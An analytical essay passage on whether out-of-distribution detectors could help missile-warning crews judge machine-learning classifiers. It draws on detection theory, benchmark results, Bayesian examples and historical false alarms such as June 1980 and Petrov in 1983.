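The third method estimates the density *p*(*x*), which describes how thickly the training data cluster around an input *x*, and flags the input if the density is below a threshold. It needs no labels and seems the most direct way to measure rarity, but it has two serious problems that better estimation would not solve.

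### Why the best test needs the distribution of attacks

The best way to separate attacks from harmless events is to compare two densities:

likelihood ratio = *p*(*x* given an attack) / *p*(*x* given a harmless event)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that for any chosen false-flag rate, a detector catches the most attacks by flagging the inputs with the highest ratio of probability under attack to probability under normal conditions. Engineers can estimate the second probability from recordings, but the first requires the distribution of attacks, which nobody has. A density detector uses only the second, so it treats equally rare inputs as equally suspicious, regardless of how likely an attack is to produce them.

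An example from Li and colleagues shows why this is a problem. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, foreign inputs follow one centered on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density detector must flag both or neither. But a value of 3 is about 55 times more probable among foreign inputs than among familiar ones, while a value of −3 is about 3,000 times less probable. Flags on the negative side therefore produce false alarms and almost no hits. To avoid them, a designer would have to know that the foreign inputs lie on the positive side.

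Missile-warning engineers would expect a large attack to involve more missiles than usual, so they could set the detector to ignore unusually quiet periods. They know much less about other features, such as whether an attacker's missiles would burn for longer or shorter than those in past tests.

Li and colleagues found the same difficulty in large image classifiers. When they chose the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular foreign set, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC rose by an average of more than 10 percentage points, but the method became worse at detecting other foreign sets. Tuning a detector on simulated attacks might likewise make it less sensitive to a real one.

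### Why "low density" depends on the coordinates

Density has another problem, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, set out. Suppose an engineer replaces a measurement *x* with *y* = *g*(*x*), where *g* is a smooth, reversible function. No information is lost, but the density changes:

density of *y* = density of *x* / |*g*′(*x*)|

Here *g*′(*x*) is the rate at which *y* changes with *x*. The density falls where the new scale spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

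Take the total brightness of an event, which an engineer could record on a plain scale or a logarithmic one. For the natural logarithm, *g*′(*x*) is 1/*x*, so the new density is the old density multiplied by the brightness. With invented figures:

| Event | Brightness | Density on the plain scale | Density on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faint missile | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A large raid | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

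The raid is by far the more unusual event on the plain scale, but the faint missile is more unusual on the logarithmic scale. A detector with a threshold of 0.002 would flag only the raid in the first case and only the faint missile in the second, although both densities are exact and describe the same two events.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that someone who knows the true density can give each point nearly any density they like through a reversible change of coordinates that alters just one coordinate. If each point has at least two measurements, they can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

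They also built an example with 15,625 pixels, most nearly black and a few white. A person would pick out the white ones as anomalies. But the white pixels all fell within a tiny range of colors, which made their density as high as that of the black ones, so a density detector would flag a shade of dark gray instead.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because changing the coordinates multiplies its top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for that reason, but acknowledge that this requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Designers can also use the probability of a whole range, such as all events brighter than 200, because that probability is the same on either scale. But to choose which ranges matter, they again have to decide what an attack would look like.

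### Foreign images that models rated as more likely

Density detectors also failed in practice, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection, then gave it photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images.

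They measured the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means the model assigns an image a higher probability density. The training photographs averaged 3.386 and new photographs of the same kinds averaged 3.464, but the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap between the new photographs and the house numbers is about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times higher. A detector that flagged low densities would have been more likely to flag the photographs it was supposed to accept than the house numbers.

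The same pattern appeared with two other kinds of density model and with other pairs of image sets. But the effect went only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely. For Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result partly to how much the pixel values in each set varied. The experiment shows that a model can assign high density to inputs from a plainly different source, but it doesn't show how well a current detector would perform, because researchers have since proposed many fixes.

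### When a detector can learn to find unfamiliar inputs

These failures might be specific to particular methods and eventually be corrected. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could succeed. They called detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, converges to the best possible error rate as the data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

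They proved that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed. The main obstacle is overlap. Let α be the share of foreign inputs, and let *R*_in and *R*_out be a detector's error rates on familiar and foreign inputs. Detection is learnable only if, for every α:

lowest possible total error = (1 − α) × lowest possible *R*_in + α × lowest possible *R*_out

The right-hand side can be zero, because a detector that never raises a flag makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that always raises a flag makes none on foreign inputs. But the two kinds of input overlap if the same measurements can come from either, as when a missile looks the same in a test and in an attack. No single detector then gets both right, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails.

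Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because many different boundaries fit the familiar data. They also found more favorable conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in class and style. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

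Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reached a somewhat more hopeful conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirmed that separation alone is insufficient, disproving one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures, but showed that detection becomes learnable if every foreign input lies at least a known distance from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept any input closer than that distance to a recorded example, because no foreign input could be there, and flag the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false flags become rarer as recordings accumulate.

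This is the best theoretical support for the claim that a working detector would flag an attack. If harmless waves never exceeded 30 missiles and an attack always had at least 100, a detector that counted missiles could rely on the gap. But the enemy chooses how many missiles to launch. It can attack with 30, or with one, and no number of harmless recordings would reveal that it planned to.

Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, a detector will eventually become accurate, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it needs. The stronger kind, in which a fixed number is enough, is possible if the familiar data also lie within a region of known size. The weaker kind would give little assurance about a warning system, since engineers could not tell whether they had collected enough recordings before an attack arrived.

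### What benchmarks and laboratory tests show

Detectors perform better in tests than the impossibility theorems might suggest, although results vary widely. Researchers compare them on a shared benchmark, OpenOOD, which divides images from outside the training classes into "near" ones, which resemble those classes, and "far" ones, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*).

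*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports some of the year's strongest results, using a general model trained on both images and text. Papers usually give the share of foreign images that a detector misses when it correctly accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Subtracting that share from 100 percent gives the proportion flagged at a false-flag rate of 5 percent:

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Type | Foreign images flagged |
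|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | NINCO (other objects) | Near | 39% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Textures | Far | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | Over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100% |

A strong method flagged every handwritten digit in one test but missed about three fifths of the foreign objects in another. An attack by hundreds of intercontinental missiles might be a "far" input for a detector that counts missiles, while a single missile of a familiar type would be at least as hard to flag as the "near" cases.

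Designers have many detectors to choose from. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its own with 22 earlier ones. But *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods do well only on particular data sets, and that its own method, though more stable, is not the best on every one. A designer who picked the detector with the best average performance on simulated attacks therefore could not be sure that it would also be the best on a real one.

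A detector that flags too much can also score well on the usual benchmark. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a harder version, which adds altered images of known classes, such as artistic renderings, to the images the detector should treat as familiar. A detector that flags every altered image will do badly on this version. It is closer to what a new-class detector would face in missile warning, where a real attack might be an altered version of the simulated ones.

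Li and colleagues argue that many of these errors follow from what the methods measure. They tested confidence-based methods on 14 image classifiers. At a false-flag rate of 5 percent, the methods missed more than 60 percent of foreign images on average, because the classifiers were confident about them. The opposite error, flagging photographs from the same source as the training data, was also common. Many of these photographs contain several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so a classifier may be unsure of the label.

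Li and colleagues got worse results with a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96.3 percent of the time on familiar data, but the confidence methods failed to flag as unfamiliar over 95 percent of the sentence pairs from one other collection and over 92 percent from a second.

They also tested several popular remedies:

- **More data and larger models.** These helped slowly. Even the largest model they tested, which had learned from images across the internet, had over 5 percent of error that no distance method could remove, because the features of foreign and familiar images overlapped.
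- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own settings.** This shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so it became less useful for detection with more data. Thousands of additional missile tests could make such a detector less likely to flag an attack.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like the known classes.
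- **Training the classifier to be unsure about foreign examples.** This improved detection on most of the image sets with new classes. It also cut the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10 percent.

The last result matters most for missile warning. Developers who trained a classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs might make it worse at recognizing an attack that looked slightly unusual, and a more sensitive novelty detector would not be worth that loss.

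The study closest to missile warning is the radar-image experiment by Rainey and colleagues. The noise they added to their simulated training images was so heavy that the targets were hard to make out. With the detector's threshold still at 1 percent, four of their classifiers gave these results on several kinds of image:

| Test images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with added noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
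| Simulated images without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real images from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs and pure noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, even though the classifiers did very well on the simulated images and made more mistakes on the real ones. A detector that is good at detecting differences from its training data can therefore be a poor guide to whether the classifier is right. On the images from the steeper angle, the most accurate classifier was the one whose detector flagged the most, although that set had only 114 images.

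The flags did help predict errors on the real images from similar angles, however. The classifiers correctly labeled 76 to 92 percent of the unflagged images there and 52 to 78 percent of the flagged ones. Across all 50 of the study's classifiers, those with fewer flags also tended to be more accurate on these images, but not on the other kinds.

These results make it quite plausible that a novelty detector for a warning classifier trained on simulated attacks would flag a real attack, even if the classifier labeled it correctly.

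### A guaranteed false-flag rate without a guaranteed hit rate

Engineers can sometimes prove an upper limit on a detector's false-flag rate rather than just estimate the rate. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) did so in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* for robots whose surroundings change gradually, such as an aircraft that taxis down the same runway as the light fades.

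Their program takes one old observation and one new one, hides which is which, and asks a neural network to pick the newer. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, so it is right half the time no matter how clever it is. The program keeps a running score that starts at 1. A correct answer multiplies the score by about 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. These factors average exactly 1, so when nothing has changed the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. After *n* answers, of which *S* are correct:

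score = exp(*S*) / ((1 + *e*) / 2)ⁿ

By Doob's inequality, a theorem about fair games, the score has at most a 1 in *C* chance of ever reaching *C*. Luo and colleagues raised an alert at 100, which guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 1 percent regardless of what the data look like or how good the network is.

The guarantee holds only if nothing has changed. A new space rocket or a regional war would also change the data, and the program would be correct to flag either as new, though the event might pose no threat to North America. The guarantee therefore covers only familiar harmless events.

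Luo and colleagues could not similarly guarantee that the program would detect a change. They write that it is "generally impossible" to guarantee how soon the program will do so, unless it raises an alert all the time, because a change can be too small to detect. In their experiments, the program detected every change, up to 11 times faster than an earlier method, but they had chosen those changes and could repeat them.

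They add that the program is not meant for a single sudden event. Its score rises too slowly to catch one. Even if the network answers correctly every time, the score takes 13 answers to pass 100. If each attack counts as one observation, the first could multiply the score by only 1.46. Counting each missile separately would trigger an alert sooner, but a salvo in a regional war could trigger it too.

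Other detectors face a more general limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. The inputs that a detector flags are one such set, so:

hit rate ≤ false-flag rate + total variation distance between attacks and harmless events

If the false-flag rate is 1 percent and the distance is 20 percent, no detector can have a hit rate above 21 percent. If an attack consists of one missile that looks exactly like a test, the distance is zero and the detector flags the attack no more often than it flags tests. For a large raid, the distance could be close to 100 percent. That raises the maximum possible hit rate, but a detector that doesn't count missiles could still miss the raid.

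Engineers can also learn more from experience about the false-flag rate than about the hit rate. If a detector flags 100 of 10,000 independent harmless events, its false-flag rate on events of that kind is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. With no real attacks on record, the data are consistent with any hit rate from 0 to 100 percent. Even if the detector flagged the first real attack, that single result would be compatible with a hit rate as low as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

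## What a flag could tell the people on watch

An officer who sees a flag knows that an input is unlike the training data, but wants to know whether missiles are coming. To judge that from a flag, the officer needs some idea of how often a real attack would raise one and how often everything else would. Discussions of novelty detection often skip this step, with some treating a flag as a reason to distrust the classifier and others treating it as a sign of an attack.

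### Distrust or alarm

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel input as an important potential source of errors in trained neural networks and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the output. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) likewise explains that detecting unfamiliar inputs matters because models make unreliable predictions on them. A crew that accepted this reasoning would give the label "attack" less weight if a flag marked the input as unfamiliar.

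The history of missile warning is a reason to distrust alarms, since no report of a nuclear missile attack has ever been correct. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs one false report. On June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch, but the display later showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD.

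Those messages gave the number of incoming missiles, and NORAD sent them constantly to check that the circuits worked. A novelty detector trained on them would have learned that the number was always zero. It would have flagged the report of 200 missiles, and the crew would have been right to distrust the display. But the detector would also have flagged the first message that correctly reported an attack.

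Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI in a similar way, to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. Operators could then recognize a warning that came from a faulty sensor. A fictional scenario from the European Leadership Network, a think tank, shows what might happen without such a check. A model trained on synthetic data has detected every test launch correctly. During a war, it reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles that does not exist. The operator has no time to verify the report, and the United States counterattacks. A flag could help at such a moment by reminding the operator that success with test launches might not carry over to a war, though a fictional scenario is not evidence about real systems.

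People in computer security often read a flag as an alarm. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes anomaly detection as treating anything unusual as suspect and worth investigating. Someone using a stolen account might log in at odd hours or read far more files than its owner does. A program that has learned the owner's habits can detect this without having seen a theft before.

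The best argument for treating a flag as a sign of a missile attack depends on how much harmless activity the sensors have recorded. If the training data cover nearly every harmless cause, a flag rules most of them out, and an attack is one of the few explanations left. LIGO's searches for gravitational-wave bursts relied on similar reasoning, but physicists have far longer than a warning crew to rule out faults.

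Computer scientists have disagreed about whether the strategy works against network intruders. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has seen before, but not novel attacks. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) replies that newer methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may help catch attacks that exploit unknown flaws. Even if that is right, the result may not carry over to nuclear warning, because network operators regularly see real intrusions and can find out whether their detectors caught them.

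The two readings conflict only when the classifier has labeled an event an attack. If the label is "space launch," a crew that distrusts it has more reason to suspect an attack, because the classifier may have mistaken a missile for a space launch. Both readings then call for a closer look. If the label is "attack," distrusting it suggests a false alarm, but under the alarm reading, the flag is further evidence that the attack is real. A crew trained only to "take flags seriously" would not know which reading to follow.

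### How little a flag means on its own

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a flag is worth:

odds of attack after a flag = odds of attack before × (hit rate / false-flag rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio for a flag. The figures in this calculation and the next are illustrative.

Suppose that the sensors record 10,000 harmless events a year, that the detector flags 1 percent of them, and that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. If an attack counts as a single event, the odds that a given event is an attack are 0.001 to 10,000, or 1 to 10 million. The value of a flag then depends on the hit rate:

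| Hit rate | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 to 1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 to 10 million |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 to 100 million |

Even if the detector never misses an attack, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 100 to only 1 to 100,000, so the crew should still expect a harmless cause. At a hit rate of 0.01, the detector flags the same share of attacks as of harmless events, so a flag doesn't change the odds. At a lower hit rate, a flag is slight evidence against an attack. This could happen if an attack consisted of well-tested missiles, while the harmless events included many odd ones, such as new space rockets and failing sensors.

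The crew would see about 100 false flags a year, or roughly two a week. For a flag to mean an even chance of attack, the designers would need a false-flag rate of 1 in 10 million, which is one false flag every thousand years. They would need about a thousand years of recordings to confirm that rate.

Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. With a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. Attacks in the missile example are 200 times rarer among events than intrusions are among these log entries.

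The yearly chance of attack is the least certain figure, but a different estimate would not make the flag credible. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50 percent. Spread evenly, 50 percent comes to about 1 percent a year, ten times the figure above. Lundgren's estimate also includes wars that begin by accident or grow out of a conventional war, so the rate for a deliberate surprise attack would be lower. Even at the full 1 percent, a flag from a perfect detector would leave the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000.

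A crisis makes much more difference. Suppose the crew concludes from intelligence reports that there is a 1 percent chance of an attack within the next day. The sensors record about 27 harmless events in a day, so the odds that a given event is the attack are about 1 to 2,700, and a flag from a perfect detector raises them to about 1 to 27. Most of the change from peacetime comes from the intelligence. The flag might become less informative in a crisis, because exercises, jamming and unusual deployments could raise the false-flag rate. If that rate rose to 10 percent, the odds after a flag would be only about 1 to 270.

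### A flag beside the label "attack"

A flag matters more once the classifier has labeled an event an attack, because it has by then screened out most harmless events. The crew has to decide between a real attack and the few things the classifier could mislabel as one, such as a sensor fault or exercise data that have leaked into the live system, as in 1979.

A detector trained on simulated attacks would rarely flag exercise data, because they resemble its training examples. It would flag most sensor faults if they produced strange readings. Suppose that the rates are 5 percent for leaked exercise data and 90 percent for faults, and that the hit rate for a real attack could be either high or low:

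| Cause of the label "attack" | Probability of a flag | Probability of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked exercise data | 5% | 95% |
| Sensor fault | 90% | 10% |
| Real attack, if the hit rate is 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| Real attack, if the hit rate is 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

At a hit rate of 0.9, a flag doesn't help tell an attack from a fault, because both raise one 90 percent of the time. At 0.1, a fault is nine times as likely as an attack to raise a flag. At either rate, a flag is evidence for an attack over leaked exercise data, by a factor of 18 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.1.

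The absence of a flag is also informative. At a hit rate of 0.9, it favors leaked exercise data over an attack by a factor of almost ten, because 95 percent of leaks would pass unflagged but only 10 percent of attacks would. At a hit rate of 0.1, it hardly favors leaks over attacks, but it makes an attack nine times more likely relative to a fault.

To combine these comparisons, the crew needs to know how likely each cause was before the detector ran. Suppose that they put a real attack at 10 percent, leaked exercise data at 30 percent and a fault at 60 percent:

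| Hit rate | Probability of attack after a flag | Probability of attack after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 14% | about 3% |
| 0.1 | about 2% | about 21% |

The same flag makes an attack somewhat more likely in the first row and much less likely in the second. The turning point with these figures is a hit rate of about 62 percent, which is how often the two harmless causes raise a flag on average. A flag is evidence for an attack if the hit rate is above that, and evidence against one if it is below. The turning point also depends on how likely each harmless cause is. If leaked exercise data were twice as likely as a fault, instead of half as likely, it would fall to about 33 percent.

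The crew therefore cannot tell whether a flag is evidence of an attack or of a fault without knowing the hit rate, which nobody can measure because there are no recorded attacks. Tests with substitutes for real attacks may mislead them. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that the unfamiliar inputs a detector meets in use may differ from those its developers used, so the usual evaluations can overstate its performance. If the crew relied on a hit rate that was too high, they could mistake evidence of a fault for evidence of an attack.

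The crew could use a best guess for the detector's hit rate. For a single flag this is mathematically correct, because only the average of the possible hit rates matters. Someone who considered every hit rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible would use 0.5, and a flag would lower the probability of attack from 10 to about 8 percent. But another analyst could reasonably prefer 0.3, which would also make a flag lower the probability, or 0.8, which would make a flag raise it. The crew would then learn little from the detector beyond the opinion of whoever chose the number.

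The starting figure of 10 percent for an attack is also high for peacetime. According to Podvig, NORAD told Senators Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year. Not every such error would look like an attack. But if one a year did, and an attack came once in a thousand years, these errors would outnumber attacks by a thousand to one, and no likelihood ratio in the table is large enough to offset that.

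### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov faced a similar problem in 1983 without a novelty detector. A siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch," and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest." After it reported five missiles, the message changed to "missile strike," as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The radar operators had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer.

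The strength of the alert increased Petrov's doubts. The computer was supposed to put each target through 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a target could have passed them all under the circumstances. People at LIGO had a similar worry about a signal that looked too perfect. If a system reports only its confidence, an operator cannot distinguish a very clear launch from an error that happens to satisfy every check.

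Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later, as quoted in Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019). His judgment was partly an educated guess. His superiors had briefed him many times that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles.

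A novelty detector measures how far an event is from past data, whereas Petrov compared the event with the attack he expected. A detector that counted missiles might have found nothing unusual about five, since satellites often record several launches close together. Petrov was in effect estimating a likelihood ratio, and he had learned from his briefings what an attack would look like, which no recording could have shown him.

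This depended heavily on the briefings. Suppose, for illustration, only 2 percent of possible American attacks would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then favor a false alarm by 25 to 1. But if the United States had planned to open a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, perhaps half of possible attacks would begin that way, and seeing five would favor neither explanation.

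Petrov later put the odds at 50-50, which suggests that he did not treat the rule as decisive. If he had counted the number of missiles as 25-to-1 evidence against an attack and still ended at even odds, he must have been about 96 percent sure without that evidence that the attack was real. He probably gave the number less weight than the story now suggests.

The rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles would also have led Petrov to dismiss a real small attack. A government might fire a handful of missiles to destroy command centers before a larger strike, or a single commander might launch without authority. A crew trained on Petrov's example would be inclined to call either one a malfunction. Podvig still thinks that an operator who cannot reach Petrov's conclusion is of little use, but he warns that assumptions about the enemy can dominate both checklists and supposedly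 sound judgment. The five-missile rule was itself such an assumption, and it happened to be right that night.

An out-of-distribution flag might have helped Petrov by giving him one more reason to doubt the system's "highest" reliability rating. Sunlight at an odd angle could well have looked unlike the launches in a training set. But the first real American attack could also have looked unlike them, in which case Petrov would have seen the same flag.

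### Reporting more than a verdict

Horowitz and colleagues point out that the Soviet satellites had measured a flash, while the screen showed an interpretation. A screen that read "flash" would have described the evidence more accurately and made the operator less likely to simply accept the computer's judgment. They add that the drawback is an extra step, because the operator must interpret the flash. That step matters when there are only minutes to respond. A compromise would be to show the measurement first and the classifier's label underneath, for example "five heat sources, rising, 180 seconds" followed by "resembles a missile launch."

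Designers could also flag the single missile, the raid and the political situation separately. A combined flag hides which of them was unfamiliar, although different causes would tend to produce different patterns:

| Cause | Single missiles | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Large attack with well-tested missiles | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| Leaked exercise data | Familiar | Familiar |
| Sensor fault that distorts the readings | Unfamiliar | Either |
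| Attack with five well-tested missiles | Familiar | Familiar |

Engineers can check part of this table against real data. If a missile looks the same in a war as in a test, they can use tests to measure how often the detector flags that type. Suppose it leaves 99 percent of real missiles and 10 percent of faults unflagged. If the single missiles were not flagged, that would favor real missiles over a fault by about ten to one, and the crew could rely on that figure without knowing how an enemy would arrange its raid. They could not use it to determine whether the missiles were part of an attack. As the last row shows, separate flags would not help the crew recognize a small attack, because it would produce the same pattern as an exercise.

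The flag could also show the training examples nearest to the event. Detectors that measure distance to the nearest neighbors have already found them, so this would take little extra computing. Agahi describes the related idea of comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known missile signatures. The crew would learn something about the hardware if the nearest examples were test flights of a Russian missile, and would know what to inspect if they were all recordings of one broken sensor. But the nearest examples to a real large raid would probably be exercises, so the crew might mistake an attack for a drill unless the screen also showed how near the examples were and where the new data had entered the system.

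Sankaran would go further and build an algorithm, trained on past false alerts and failures of warning systems, that could generate arguments that an alert is false. This would address a real gap, because the meaning of a flag depends as much on faults as on attacks. But the known cases, which include a test tape, a bad chip and sunlight on clouds, are few and unlike one another. Engineers could add to them by deliberately breaking sensors and software on a separate test system, and then measure how often a novelty detector flags each kind of fault. They would still not know how often the algorithm would generate arguments that a real attack is a false alert, which might be its most dangerous mistake.

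Each of these additions takes some of the crew's attention. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with a "firehose of information" during a crisis. Three flags, a list of examples and an argument for a false alarm might be useful to an analyst with an hour but harmful to an officer with three minutes. Designers could limit the officer's first screen to the measurement, the label and which level was unfamiliar, and put the rest on later screens.

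### Deciding beforehand what a flag changes

The June 1980 alarms show what can happen when a crew distrusts a display but has no procedure for saying so. During the first alarm, every command post became convinced that the data were wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon still raised the missile display conference to a threat assessment conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The episode lasted more than half an hour. When the error returned three days later, Strategic Air Command again sent its bomber crews to start their engines, even though the fault was known by then. It kept its own alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

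Podvig suggests that a checklist option like "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. The operators apparently did not feel they could improvise one. A flag could trigger such an option, but only if someone had decided in advance what it allowed the crew to do.

Without such a decision, crews might respond in opposite ways. Horowitz and colleagues describe two well-documented tendencies. People who trust an automated system may follow it despite evidence that it is wrong. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in experiments that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. A crew that had seen two false flags a week for years might ignore the next one, or no longer trust the classifier at all.

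Governments would probably want different rules. US officials worry most about a false report of an attack, according to Horowitz and colleagues, while Chinese officials worry more that their systems would miss a real one. The US might therefore let a flag slow the process down, while China might treat it as a reason to prepare. If both did so, the same burst of unfamiliar data could leave US officials calmer and Chinese officials more alarmed.

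The most defensible rule is that a flag should prompt a check but not change the assessment. The crew could call the sensor sites, find out whether an exercise was running, and wait for a second kind of sensor if time allowed. These checks distinguish an attack from other explanations regardless of the detector's hit rate. Suppose a radar would report missiles in 95 percent of real attacks but in only 1 percent of satellite faults. Its confirmation would favor an attack over a fault by 95 to 1, far more than a flag with an unknown hit rate could justify. The rule would also need a time limit so that checking a flag could not use up the whole warning time.

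Someone outside the crew would have to write and test these rules. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for independent "fail-safe reviews" that take account of AI and periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental or unauthorized use. Williams notes that AI may undermine past reviews' assumption that engineers can adequately test a technology before relying on it. Engineers cannot, for example, test how often a novelty detector would flag real attacks.

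### How much of the work to give to machine learning

Some people would avoid the problem by keeping machine learning out of warning altogether. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, considers AI risky for early warning because there is no real data from a nuclear conflict to train it on. Scharre argued in the debate covered by Breaking Defense that AI is nowhere near reliable enough for uses with "zero tolerance for failures." Rule-based software also has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same input every time, and an engineer can find out why. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, worries that operators would have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network's mistake.

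Keeping machine learning out of warning systems would remove errors nobody can explain, but unfamiliar events would still occur. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations too, because they can only follow the rules people gave them. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 came from systems built long before modern machine learning. A rule based on past launches may also fail on the first real attack, and a rule-based system would have no flag to warn the crew.

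Others would use AI widely and keep only the final decision for people. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong." He expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning, but would reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Strategic Command takes a similar position in a 2025 statement quoted by Mishra and Reiner, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Williams replies that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI's assessments, or if AI leaves them so little time to decide that they have to. A president who hears that an attack is under way, and not that a classifier flagged one, would still choose the response, but would be acting on the classifier's judgment without knowing it.

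A narrower approach would confine machine learning to subtasks with plenty of real examples. Scharre accepted this for some military tasks. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile, to reduce false tracks. Engineers can test such software on thousands of real objects and measure how often a novelty detector's flags on them are mistaken.

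The boundary would be hard to maintain because warning systems combine the outputs of their components. NORAD's Pathfinder program, for instance, merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, according to Mishra and Reiner. Every learned component could be working within its well-sampled task while the combined picture showed a situation that none of them had been tested on. The approach therefore works only if rules and people, not another learned model, combine the outputs into a judgment about an attack, and if the crew can still see each component's flags.

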